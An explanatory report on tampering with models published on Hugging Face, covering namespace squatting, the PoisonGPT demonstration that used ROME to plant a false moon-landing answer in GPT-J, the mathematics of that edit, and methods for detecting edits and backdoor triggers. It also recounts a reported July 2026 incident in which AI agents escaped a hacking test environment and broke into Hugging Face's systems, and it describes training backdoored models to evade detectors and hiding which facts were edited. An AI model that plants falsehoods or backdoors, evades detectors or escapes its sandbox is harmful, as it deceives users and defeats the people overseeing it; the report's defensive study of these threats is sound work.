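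A missing badge is weak evidence of fraud, because individuals and unpaid research groups cannot get one under these rules. A company that accepted only verified publishers would block squatters but also many legitimate derivative models.

Such a policy is also hard to apply automatically. Protect AI wrote in 2024 that people easily overlook a missing badge on the website, and that a program downloading a model cannot tell whether the publisher is verified. The second point still seems true of the download itself, since the 2026 changelog entries include a filter for models by author but no option to accept only verified publishers. However, a company can put a separate program between its developers and the hub to check first. Protect AI advertised its own scanner, Guardian, as able to screen for verified organisations.

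A simpler check is a list of approved publisher names. This would stop facebook-llama but not namespace reuse, because in that case the attacker has a name already on the list. For publishers that had a badge, checking for it at every download should be safer, since a stranger who registers the abandoned name would have to prove control of the old domain to restore the badge.

Neither check helps if an attacker breaks into the publisher's real account, which keeps its name and badge. 5stars217 expected attackers to turn to this method, as they had on npm, and proposed compulsory two-factor login for the owners of popular repositories. Hugging Face says organisations on paid plans can now choose to require it of their members. Two changes in 2026 make credentials harder to steal from publishers who adopt them. Since June, automated systems have been able to publish models without storing an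 access token that an attacker could steal, and users can now sign in with a passkey, such as a fingerprint or security key, instead of a password.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

All these precautions depend on the hub delivering the files that the publisher uploaded. An intruder with enough access to the hub could replace a model's weights without changing its address, publisher or badge. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. They had escaped from a research environment during a test of their hacking abilities, according to the security software company Elastic.

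Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models. Its notice of 16 July is more definite about its own software packages, which it had "verified clean", and does not explain how it checked the models. A fuller, 23-page report followed on 27 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to Elastic, the report found that the only customer content the intruder had accessed was a set of solutions to hacking exercises in five datasets, and again found no sign of tampering with other models or datasets. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such findings "bounded" because the absence of an unauthorised package release does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to change a package.

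## PoisonGPT: an edited model under a near-copy of EleutherAI's name

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a start-up in Paris, put an altered copy of GPT-J on Hugging Face under the publisher name EleuterAI, which is EleutherAI without the h. The company called the model PoisonGPT. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, it answered Yuri Gagarin, who was the first person in space but never went to the moon. On most other questions it behaved like the original. Its payload was a wrong answer, unlike the payloads described so far, which were code that runs on a user's machine. MITRE included PoisonGPT among the 2023 case studies in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

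### The edit and the upload

*PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin's post about the project on the company's blog, begins with an imaginary school that wants a chatbot to teach history. The staff have heard good things about EleutherAI's model, so they download it and share a chatbot built on it with their students. When a student asks about the moon landing, the chatbot names Gagarin. It answers the next question correctly, so there is no obvious sign that anything is wrong with the model.

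The two researchers downloaded GPT-J from EleutherAI's real repository. They then wrote a short request containing the subject "first man who landed on the moon", the sentence pattern "The {} was", and the new ending "Yuri Gagarin". They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to change the model's weights to fit the request. They uploaded the edited model to a new repository under the name EleuterAI and published the editing code in an online notebook so others could repeat the work.

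In their demonstration, they asked the model "Who was the first person to set foot on the moon?", which is worded differently from the sentence they had edited, so the false answer had spread to at least one paraphrase. They also reported that the edited and original models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on the standard benchmark ToxiGen, and argued that evaluation could hardly detect such an edit.

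Huynh and Hardouin called the impersonation step "(Optional)" in their post. An attacker could publish an edited model under an honest name and attract users in some other way, and they imagined a state spending enough to put its model at the top of a leaderboard. They considered the false name easy to defend against because it depended on a user forgetting the h, and because only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to the real account. This was too optimistic, since people also reach a lookalike through a link or a copied line of code, and Legit Security showed a few months later that a stranger could take over a genuine name after its owner gave it up.

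The first code sample in the surviving version of the post loads `mithril-security/gpt-j-6B`, the company's own repository, instead of the lookalike. Hugging Face had disabled the lookalike by then, and a note added to the post tells readers to use the company's copy for testing. A later benchmark command still uses `EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B`, so Mithril Security probably changed the first sample when it added the note. In this version, the post's hypothetical school believes it is downloading EleutherAI's model, but the code it runs names Mithril Security.

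### Who downloaded it

The false repository had more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh, who was also the company's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. He thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone had dropped the h by accident and used the model without knowing. He had an interest in playing down the harm, but the low download count supports his view. The downloads may also have come from far fewer than 40 people. Nobody is known to have relied on the model believing it was EleutherAI's.

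The model's page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Someone who loaded the model with a line of code would not have seen the warning. The researchers did not compare how often people went on to use the model with and without seeing the warning, so the demonstration revealed less about deception than it could have.

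Hugging Face acted after Mithril Security disclosed what it had done. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, a copy of the ATLAS record, gives the same order of events and classifies the case as an exercise. Huynh said that the company had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned its plan to upload the model. No check is known to have flagged the upload, and it is unknown how long the model would have stayed up if the researchers had said nothing.

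Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, said the company removed the upload because "intentionally deceptive content goes against our content policy". The edited weights remained available on Mithril Security's own Hugging Face page, which in November 2025 still listed a gpt-j-6B last updated on 2 July 2023, with two likes. The model's name doesn't indicate that it was edited, though the page does identify the real publisher. Another model on the page, falcon-7b-backdoor, is identified as backdoored in its name.

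### Where ROME looks for a fact

ROME began as a research tool for studying how language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where a model retrieves a fact and then tested their account by rewriting the weights there. They warned in the same paper that people could abuse direct editing to add "malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data".

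GPT-J processes text in 28 layers. For every token (a word or piece of a word), it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to that list in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. ROME edits a matrix in one of these MLPs.

To find the important places, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts that it knew. They ran each one three times:

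1. The first run was normal. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it recorded every hidden state and the probability of the correct answer, Seattle.
2. The second run added random noise to the tokens of the subject, here "Space Needle". On average, the probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%.
3. The third run kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

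Restoring one state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. In further tests at the same token, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name. GPT-J showed a similar pattern, though attention in its first layers seemed to matter more. There were exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the first word was decisive.

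*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that edits do not necessarily work best at the places tracing identifies. This weakens the case that an edit succeeds because it changes the place where the fact is stored. It makes little difference to an attacker, who needs only one layer where the edit works. The same paper applied ROME to Mamba, a model with a different architecture, so the technique is not confined to models like GPT-J.

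### Keys, values and the update

An MLP of this kind has two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a list of numbers k. The second, W, turns k into the output Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values. A key k represents a subject, and the value Wk represents what the model retrieves about it. To change a fact, ROME finds the subject's key k*, computes a value v* that would produce the new answer, and alters W so that it maps k* to v*.

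To get the key k, ROME runs the model with random lead-in text before the subject, records k at the subject's last token, and averages the results. The researchers used 50 lead-ins of 2 to 10 tokens each because the preceding words affect the key. The subject in the PoisonGPT request ends with "moon". The question about setting foot on the moon ends with the same word, which may help explain why it also produced the false answer.

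Finding v* takes an optimisation. The program tries a vector z as the MLP's output at that token and adjusts z to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(z) = average over lead-ins of [ −log P(new answer | lead-in + prompt, z) ] + D(z)

The first part is small when the model is likely to give the new answer after the prompt. D(z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares how the model continues "[subject] is a" with and without z. Keeping it small helps preserve the model's general idea of the subject. The weights stay fixed during this step, and the best z becomes v*.

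The last step is to change W with as little disturbance as possible to everything else in the store. Let the columns of a matrix K be the existing keys and those of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is already the best fit to them in the least-squares sense, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Such a W satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error while also meeting the condition W′k* = v*. The standard way to handle a condition of this kind is to add a term with a multiplier, here a vector Λ, and set the derivative to zero. The result is

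W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C written for KKᵀ, what remains is (W′ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Since C is symmetric and, by assumption, has an inverse, this gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Putting this into the condition W′k* = v* determines the multiplier:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The numerator is the value the store should return minus the one it returns now. The denominator is a single number that scales the correction. The added matrix can change every number in W, but it is a column vector times a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of one another. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, hence the method's name.

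Nobody has the complete list of keys behind a trained layer, so the researchers estimated C by running a sample of Wikipedia text through the model. They need to do this only once per layer. After that, inserting a fact whose k* and v* are known takes one short calculation.

### A two-dimensional example

The keys in a real model are very long vectors, but keys with two numbers are enough to show how the edit works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. Before the edit, W maps the key k* = (1, 0) to (1, 0). The edit should make W map it to v* = (0, 1) instead.

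The difference v* − Wk* is (−1, 1). Because C is the identity, C⁻¹k* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. So Λ = (−1, 1), and the update adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to W, which gives W′ the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

For any key k, the formula gives W′k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*) is the share of the correction applied to k.

| Key | Value before | Share s | Value after |
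|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changed the target key's value as intended and left the value of the key at right angles to it unchanged. The third key partly overlaps with the target, so its value also received 60% of the correction, which was not intended. If the third key represented a related subject, the model might now give a different answer about that subject too. This depends on the later layers, since a shifted value does not always change the word the model chooses.

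C can prevent some of this spillover. If the store's existing keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹k* is (1, −0.75). The share for (0.6, 0.8) is now 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so its value doesn't change. But the value for the key (0, 1), which isn't in this store, moves from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). The calculation protects the keys that were common in the sample text, but it can change the values of others more. A real layer also receives many more keys than it has dimensions, so the calculation cannot protect them all.

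### How precise the edits were

Meng and colleagues tested ROME with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. Each record also has two paraphrases of the statement and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer is true and should not change. They tested 2,000 of these records on GPT-J and got the following results, in per cent.

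| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in paraphrases | Keeps neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning means further training, here on the one new statement. MEND uses a second network to predict how the weights should change. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the falsehood but ruined nearly 90% of the neighbouring answers, which a user would soon notice. Limiting the changes protected those answers, but the falsehood often failed to appear when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well at both preserving neighbouring answers and producing the falsehood across different wordings, which helps explain its appeal for a demonstration like PoisonGPT.

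"Prefers" means only that the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. With ROME, the average gap was 99.4 percentage points for the edited statements and 74.1 points for paraphrases, so the edit was weaker on paraphrases than the 99.1% in the table suggests.

In the ROME paper's tests, the edited model retained neighbouring facts 4.1 percentage points less often than the original model. This figure does not support Huynh and Hardouin's claim that their edited model works accurately for all prompts except the target one. Their post shows that one unrelated answer was correct and that a general benchmark score barely changed, but it includes no measurement of neighbouring questions, such as who commanded Apollo 11, where spillover is most likely. Meng and colleagues had already found a similar problem with an older test. It used randomly chosen facts, so it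 detected little of the damage, which tends to affect closely related subjects.

Some side effects don't show up in such scores. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine and had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister, though the researchers had requested neither statement. A successful edit can lead the model to generate further falsehoods that fit the first, which would make a planted lie more persuasive to some readers and easier for others to catch. The writing may also suffer a little. Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts and found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent than those from limited fine-tuning.

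ROME also changes a fact in one direction only. In the paper's example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. PoisonGPT may well still have correctly completed a sentence that began with Neil Armstrong's name. A history student who asked about both the moon landing and Armstrong could therefore have received contradictory answers.

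These scores are for models from 2019 and 2021. They are good evidence about GPT-J, the model that Mithril Security edited, and much weaker evidence about today's larger models.

### More facts, and more training

PoisonGPT contained one inserted false fact. Rewriting a whole period of history would require many, and ROME was not designed for edits on that scale. Meng and colleagues described it as a tool for studying one fact at a time and developed a separate method for inserting many at once. The Gagarin edit is not evidence that such a large rewrite would go unnoticed.

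The two-dimensional example shows one reason why repeated edits are difficult. After the first edit, the key (0.6, 0.8) returns (0, 1.4) instead of its old value. If the attacker restores that value with a second edit, again with C as the identity, the missing difference is (0.6, −0.6) and the new matrix has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, 0.52). This matrix returns the right value for (0.6, 0.8), but the first edit's key, (1, 0), now returns (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1). The second edit has undone more than a third of the first. With hundreds of facts, each edit could disturb many earlier ones unless the method accounts for them all together.

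How long an edit lasts matters because users often train or compress a downloaded model before putting it to work. Suppose further training changes the edited matrix by Δ and changes earlier layers so that the subject's key moves by δ. The layer then returns

(W′ + Δ)(k* + δ) = v* + W′δ + Δ(k* + δ).

The first term is the planted value, and the other two are disturbances. If the disturbances are small, the model probably still gives the false answer. An edit would therefore plausibly survive mild compression or a short round of training on an unrelated subject, and training on accurate accounts of the moon landing would plausibly weaken it. But the equation covers only one layer, and later layers could also change how they respond to v*. The 2022 scores compare a model before and after an edit, so they don't show whether an edit would survive a user's own training.

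Other hidden behaviour has persisted through safety training, as the full title of Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* states. Its researchers trained a model to behave well during evaluation and change later (cited in Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). Because they produced the behaviour through training, their result may not apply to a single edit in one matrix.

### AICert, the product behind the demonstration

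The PoisonGPT post also advertised AICert, a tool for proving how a model was trained. Mithril Security said it would launch the tool soon and invited readers to join a waiting list. Vice called the project a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". Tousignant agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue, but said that the company's framing served its advertising goals and that the project really demonstrated how little users know about training data.

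In their post, Huynh and Hardouin present the missing link between a model and its training as the main problem and treat the false name as a detail. Their commercial motive helps explain this emphasis, since their product addressed the missing link. The motive doesn't make the demonstration false, and anyone can check that the edit works because the code is public.

Their argument was that publishing the training data and code is not enough. Small random differences in hardware and software mean that a second training run won't produce identical weights, and repeating the training of a large model would often cost too much anyway. An outsider therefore cannot confirm a developer's account by repeating the work. AICert was meant to record the training as it happened. According to Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the description in its code repository, the process runs as follows:

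1. The developer writes a settings file that pins the starting model and the training data.
2. AICert starts a machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an operating system that Mithril Security prepared. A Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers, records hashes of the software as the machine starts, so that any change to it shows.
3. The developer's computer compares those hashes with the expected ones and breaks off the connection if they differ.
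4. The machine trains the model while cut off from outside data, then returns the weights with a signed certificate that links them to the recorded inputs.

A user can then check the certificate to see which model, data and settings went into the result. If someone later edits the weights with ROME, the weights no longer match the certificate.

AICert would have given limited protection against PoisonGPT. The impersonator could have published no certificate, and a user who had not noticed the missing "h" in the name would probably not have noticed a missing certificate either, unless the downloading software required one. An attacker could also obtain a genuine certificate by openly training the model on a file that contains the Gagarin claim. The certificate would identify the file correctly, but someone would still have to read the file to find the false claim. Mithril Security acknowledged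 that AICert does not inspect code or data for threats. A hash published by EleutherAI would have been enough just to detect that GPT-J's weights had changed.

AICert appeared about a year after the waiting list, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Millet announced it in *AICert v1.0* as a way to create "unforgeable model cards". In July 2024, Aguirre and Millet described it more cautiously as a proof of concept that covered only fine-tuning, so it could not have certified GPT-J's original training. No third party had audited it, and it could not yet detect poisoned models or data.

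Few people seem to have adopted AICert. As of May 2025, its code repository had 15 stars and two forks, and had last been changed in June 2024. The repository's description still included a warning not to use AICert in production.

By then the company had shifted its focus to LaVague, a framework for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, according to the French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025). H Company, another Paris start-up, bought the company in 2024, according to Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025). H's chief executive, Charles Kantor, told Sifted that H had wanted the company's security expertise and staff. Neither report mentions AICert.

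## Whether tests or comparisons can expose altered weights

The evidence that PoisonGPT could pass for the original came from ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%, so Huynh and Hardouin argued that if a hub tested every upload against a pass mark, the edited copy would pass whenever the original did.

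ToxiGen did not expose the ROME edit because it tests for toxicity and doesn't cover who landed on the moon. The score could have fallen only if the edit had damaged the model widely enough to change how it judged hateful statements, so the result is fair evidence that ROME did little general damage. Other evaluations could still expose the edit, since a single question about the moon landing brought out the false answer.

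### The odds of asking the right question

A tester who doesn't know the subject of an edit can only ask many questions and hope that one of them touches it. Let N be the number of different questions the tester might ask, and suppose the edit changes the answer to one of them. The first random question misses it with probability (N − 1)/N, the second with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that n different questions all miss is

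(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n)/(N − n + 1) = (N − n)/N,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The chance of a hit is therefore n/N. A benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn from a million would include the altered one 0.1% of the time, and an even chance would take half a million questions.

Real edits are somewhat easier to find because they also affect answers to reworded questions and sometimes to questions about related facts. If m of the N possible questions would expose the edit, the chance that a benchmark of n questions includes at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ. With 20 such questions in the million, the same benchmark would expose the edit about 2% of the time.

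Even if a test includes a question that the altered model gets wrong, the tester might not notice. One extra wrong answer in 1,000 lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, and unaltered models make mistakes too. Before any edit, GPT-J rated the false answer as more likely than the true one in 16.3% of Meng and colleagues' tests. A stricter pass mark would reject unaltered models along with altered ones, a difficulty that Huynh and Hardouin also raised. Comparing the suspect model's answers with the original's one by one would help, because two copies of the same model should hardly ever give different answers. But this requires a copy of the original, and anyone who has one can compare the files instead.

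Tests are much less likely to expose altered behaviour that stays dormant until the prompt contains a trigger, which researchers call a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the models almost always agreed with the user instead, while their accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 88%. The trigger is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

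Some triggers are combinations of conditions rather than fixed phrases. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to favour redistribution only when a prompt both claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a policy position. A benchmark could cover each condition separately and never trigger the behaviour.

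### Recovering a ROME edit from the weights

Examining the weights avoids having to guess which question would expose an edit. The editing method ROME changes a single matrix. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what ROME had changed without access to the original matrix or the wording of the edit.

The tool EditScope recovers the planted answer from an edited matrix. Its developers put 600 edited matrices into the model one after another and trained the other weights in the same layer until the model produced the planted answer in response to five meaningless tokens. In tests on new edits to GPT-J, the tool produced the right answer for 97.6% of them, and for 94.4% when the facts were of a kind absent from the training examples. Given PoisonGPT's edited matrix, a tool like this might well produce "Yuri Gagarin", though it would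 not identify the question.

To get this result, the investigator must know or guess which editing method the attacker used and find the edited layer before applying the tool. The 600 training examples were also edits to the same model, so whoever builds the tool needs a clean copy of that model, even if later users do not.

Youssef and colleagues also tried to undo edits using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. ROME makes the planted answer so prominent that its update tends to show up among the largest components. In GPT-J, the largest component had a cosine similarity of 0.77 to the update. They removed the largest components and checked the next word the model produced for 310 edited facts. The table gives the best results for each model.

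| Model | Components removed | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the false answer was easier than restoring the true one. The method also worked less well on Qwen2.5, where the largest components resembled the update less. Llama 3 performed about as well on six standard language tests after the repair as before it.

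A user would first need a reason to suspect an edit, and the same procedure offers a clue. The researchers removed between 0 and 15 components and had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages each time. Edited versions of GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. For Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. A user can't work out from these averages how often the check would flag an unedited model.

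### Searching for hidden triggers

Backdoors have received more attention than edited facts. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on them called TrojAI from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main detection approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but is much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computing power but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

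Reese and colleagues nevertheless describe large language models as an unsolved problem because the possible inputs are so numerous and triggers can be so subtle. They also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A strange reaction to a particular input therefore does not prove that somebody tampered with the model.

Several methods from 2026 try to find triggers in language models without knowing them in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that uses memorisation. When the scanner prompts a backdoored model with special tokens from the chat template, the model often reproduces pieces of the attacker's poisoning data. The scanner then tests suspicious fragments of this text as triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of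 the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need to find the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a clean one, which can come from a different family. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. One of their backdoored models quoted Voldemort when users expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. For that model, the difference was very large on the trigger prompts and noticeable on related ones, which could lead an investigator to the trigger's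 subject.

Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any further training affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares these scores with those from clean fine-tunes. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, the highest-scoring token was "ledger".

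Microsoft gives no detection rate in its announcement, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on backdoors with a fixed response. In the table, the ranking score for Haselhorst and colleagues runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant groups of prompts come first.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Result |
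|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The suspect's files | Detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, ordinary prompts and some test prompts related to the trigger | Scored 0.30 to 0.80 on eight backdoored models, against 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order |
| Khilar | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it | Recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |

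Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. On a hub with more than 3 million models, a 1% rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups of test prompts that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. This is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string of characters. Khilar's 14 successes all came from models with well under a billion parameters.

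PoisonGPT would be difficult for these methods to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised poisoned training data. A ROME edit uses no such data. Khilar's method looks for triggers learned through fine-tuning. The activation comparison seems the most promising, because a broad set of prompts could easily include a question about the moon landing, but its results don't cover ROME edits.

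Attackers may also adapt to a known detector. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with penalties of various strengths for standing out on the detection measure. The detector failed to recover the trigger from any of them, while the backdoors still worked every time. Detection held up better when Haselhorst and colleagues trained suspect models to keep their activations close to those of the clean model. They found that this attack could not hide the behaviour without weakening it, though a different attack might.

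Detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites proofs, based on cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient examination of the weights can detect. The proofs cover certain simple networks and image models, and they assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. They rule out an efficient scanner that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model, but they don't establish that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a model like GPT-J.

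### Comparing the files with the original

If an upload is supposed to be an unmodified copy of GPT-J, comparing file hashes is a much simpler check. A file hash is a short string calculated from all the bytes in a file, so changing any of the weights changes the hash. A user who has the correct hash for EleutherAI's 24.2 GB file can detect PoisonGPT without prompting it, and doesn't need to know what the attacker changed or how.

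A hash check can expose altered weights only if the expected hash comes from somewhere the impersonator doesn't control, such as the developer's website or a copy the user downloaded earlier from the genuine repository. A hash copied from the impersonator's page will match the download because it is the hash of the edited file, so the match proves only that the user received the file the page describes.

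Pinning a version protects a user who chose a genuine copy of GPT-J, but a user who pins one from the lookalike EleuterAI will keep getting the edited model. Users who pin a genuine but faulty upload also miss the publisher's later corrections, such as the one EleutherAI made to GPT-J.

Hashes also change for innocent reasons. Converting GPT-J from pickle to safetensors keeps every weight but produces a different file, and comparing the two hashes cannot show that the weights are the same. For a declared derivative, a mismatch with the original is expected.

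A developer can also sign a release with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the files and whether they have changed since. Users need to get the public key from a trustworthy source, because an impersonator can sign an edited model and publish their own public key on the fake page.

With both sets of weights at hand, an investigator can subtract one from the other to see where they differ. After a ROME edit, the difference is zero in every matrix except one. In that matrix it is

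W′ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

a column of numbers times a row, and so a matrix of rank one.

In GPT-J, the matrix that ROME edits has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, for a total of 67,108,864 numbers, about 1.1% of the model's 6.05 billion. The edit can change all of them, but 20,480 numbers (4,096 + 16,384) fully describe the change. At four bytes each, they would take up about 82 kilobytes.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many matrices, so a single rank-one difference would strongly suggest a deliberate edit. Saving the copy at lower precision makes this pattern harder to see, because rounding changes numbers throughout the model. An investigator can largely correct for this by rounding the original the same way before subtracting. An attacker could also obscure the pattern by training the model further after the edit. The copy would then differ from the original in even more places, so it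 would be harder to pass off as an unmodified GPT-J but easier to pass off as a derivative.

The difference can also reveal the subject of the edit. Multiplying it by C gives

(W′ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ,

so every row is now a multiple of k*, the key that represents the subject. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, used this property to identify edited facts. They ran a list of candidate subjects through the original model and looked for keys that pointed in the same direction. For each subject they found, they then tried a list of sentence patterns and looked for those that made the edited model much more certain of its answer than the original.

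In the reported tests on GPT-J, with 100 facts edited at once by MEMIT, a later method related to ROME, the first step found 95% of the subjects. The second ranked the correct sentence pattern first in half the cases and among the top 20 in 99%. The method worked even with C estimated from just 100 samples of text. However, it needs the original model, knowledge of the editing method, and lists that contain the right subject and pattern. To find PoisonGPT's edit, a tester would have to think of including the first man on the moon in the list of subjects.

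Sun and colleagues were mainly concerned about privacy, because developers who use editing to remove personal information may not want others to recover it. The protection they propose would be just as useful to an attacker. It mixes the keys of unrelated subjects into the update while keeping the effect on the edited facts. In a test on Llama 3 with 100 edited subjects, this moved the true subjects' average position in the ranking from 51, which is almost perfect, to 394. The edits still worked 96% of the time. The altered weights would still fail a hash check, because the technique hides only which subjects were edited.

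### Tests of descent from a known model

Other tests check whether one model descends from another. They can work after fine-tuning, which makes a hash useless, and some need only the model's answers. People use them mainly in disputes over licences and credit.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models began training from separate random weights. The order of the units within a layer has no effect on a model's output. The seventh units of two independently trained models therefore have no particular reason to resemble each other, but those of a model and its fine-tuned copy usually remain similar. The test pairs each unit in one model with its best match in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the researchers can calculate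 the exact probability that the pairs would follow the original order this closely by chance.

Researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The test still recognised one model as a descendant of Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion tokens. Someone could defeat this test by shuffling a model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged. The researchers therefore developed a second test that aligns the units first, although it doesn't give exact probabilities.

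A test of this kind would correctly find overwhelming evidence that PoisonGPT descends from GPT-J, because Mithril Security started with the genuine weights and left 27 of the 28 layers untouched. The test measures whether two models share an origin, so it would not show whether someone has since added a false fact.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model is derived from another using only their outputs. The test gives both models the same random prompts and calculates the share for which they produce the same next token. It then checks whether this share is higher than the suspect model's agreement with a set of unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed.

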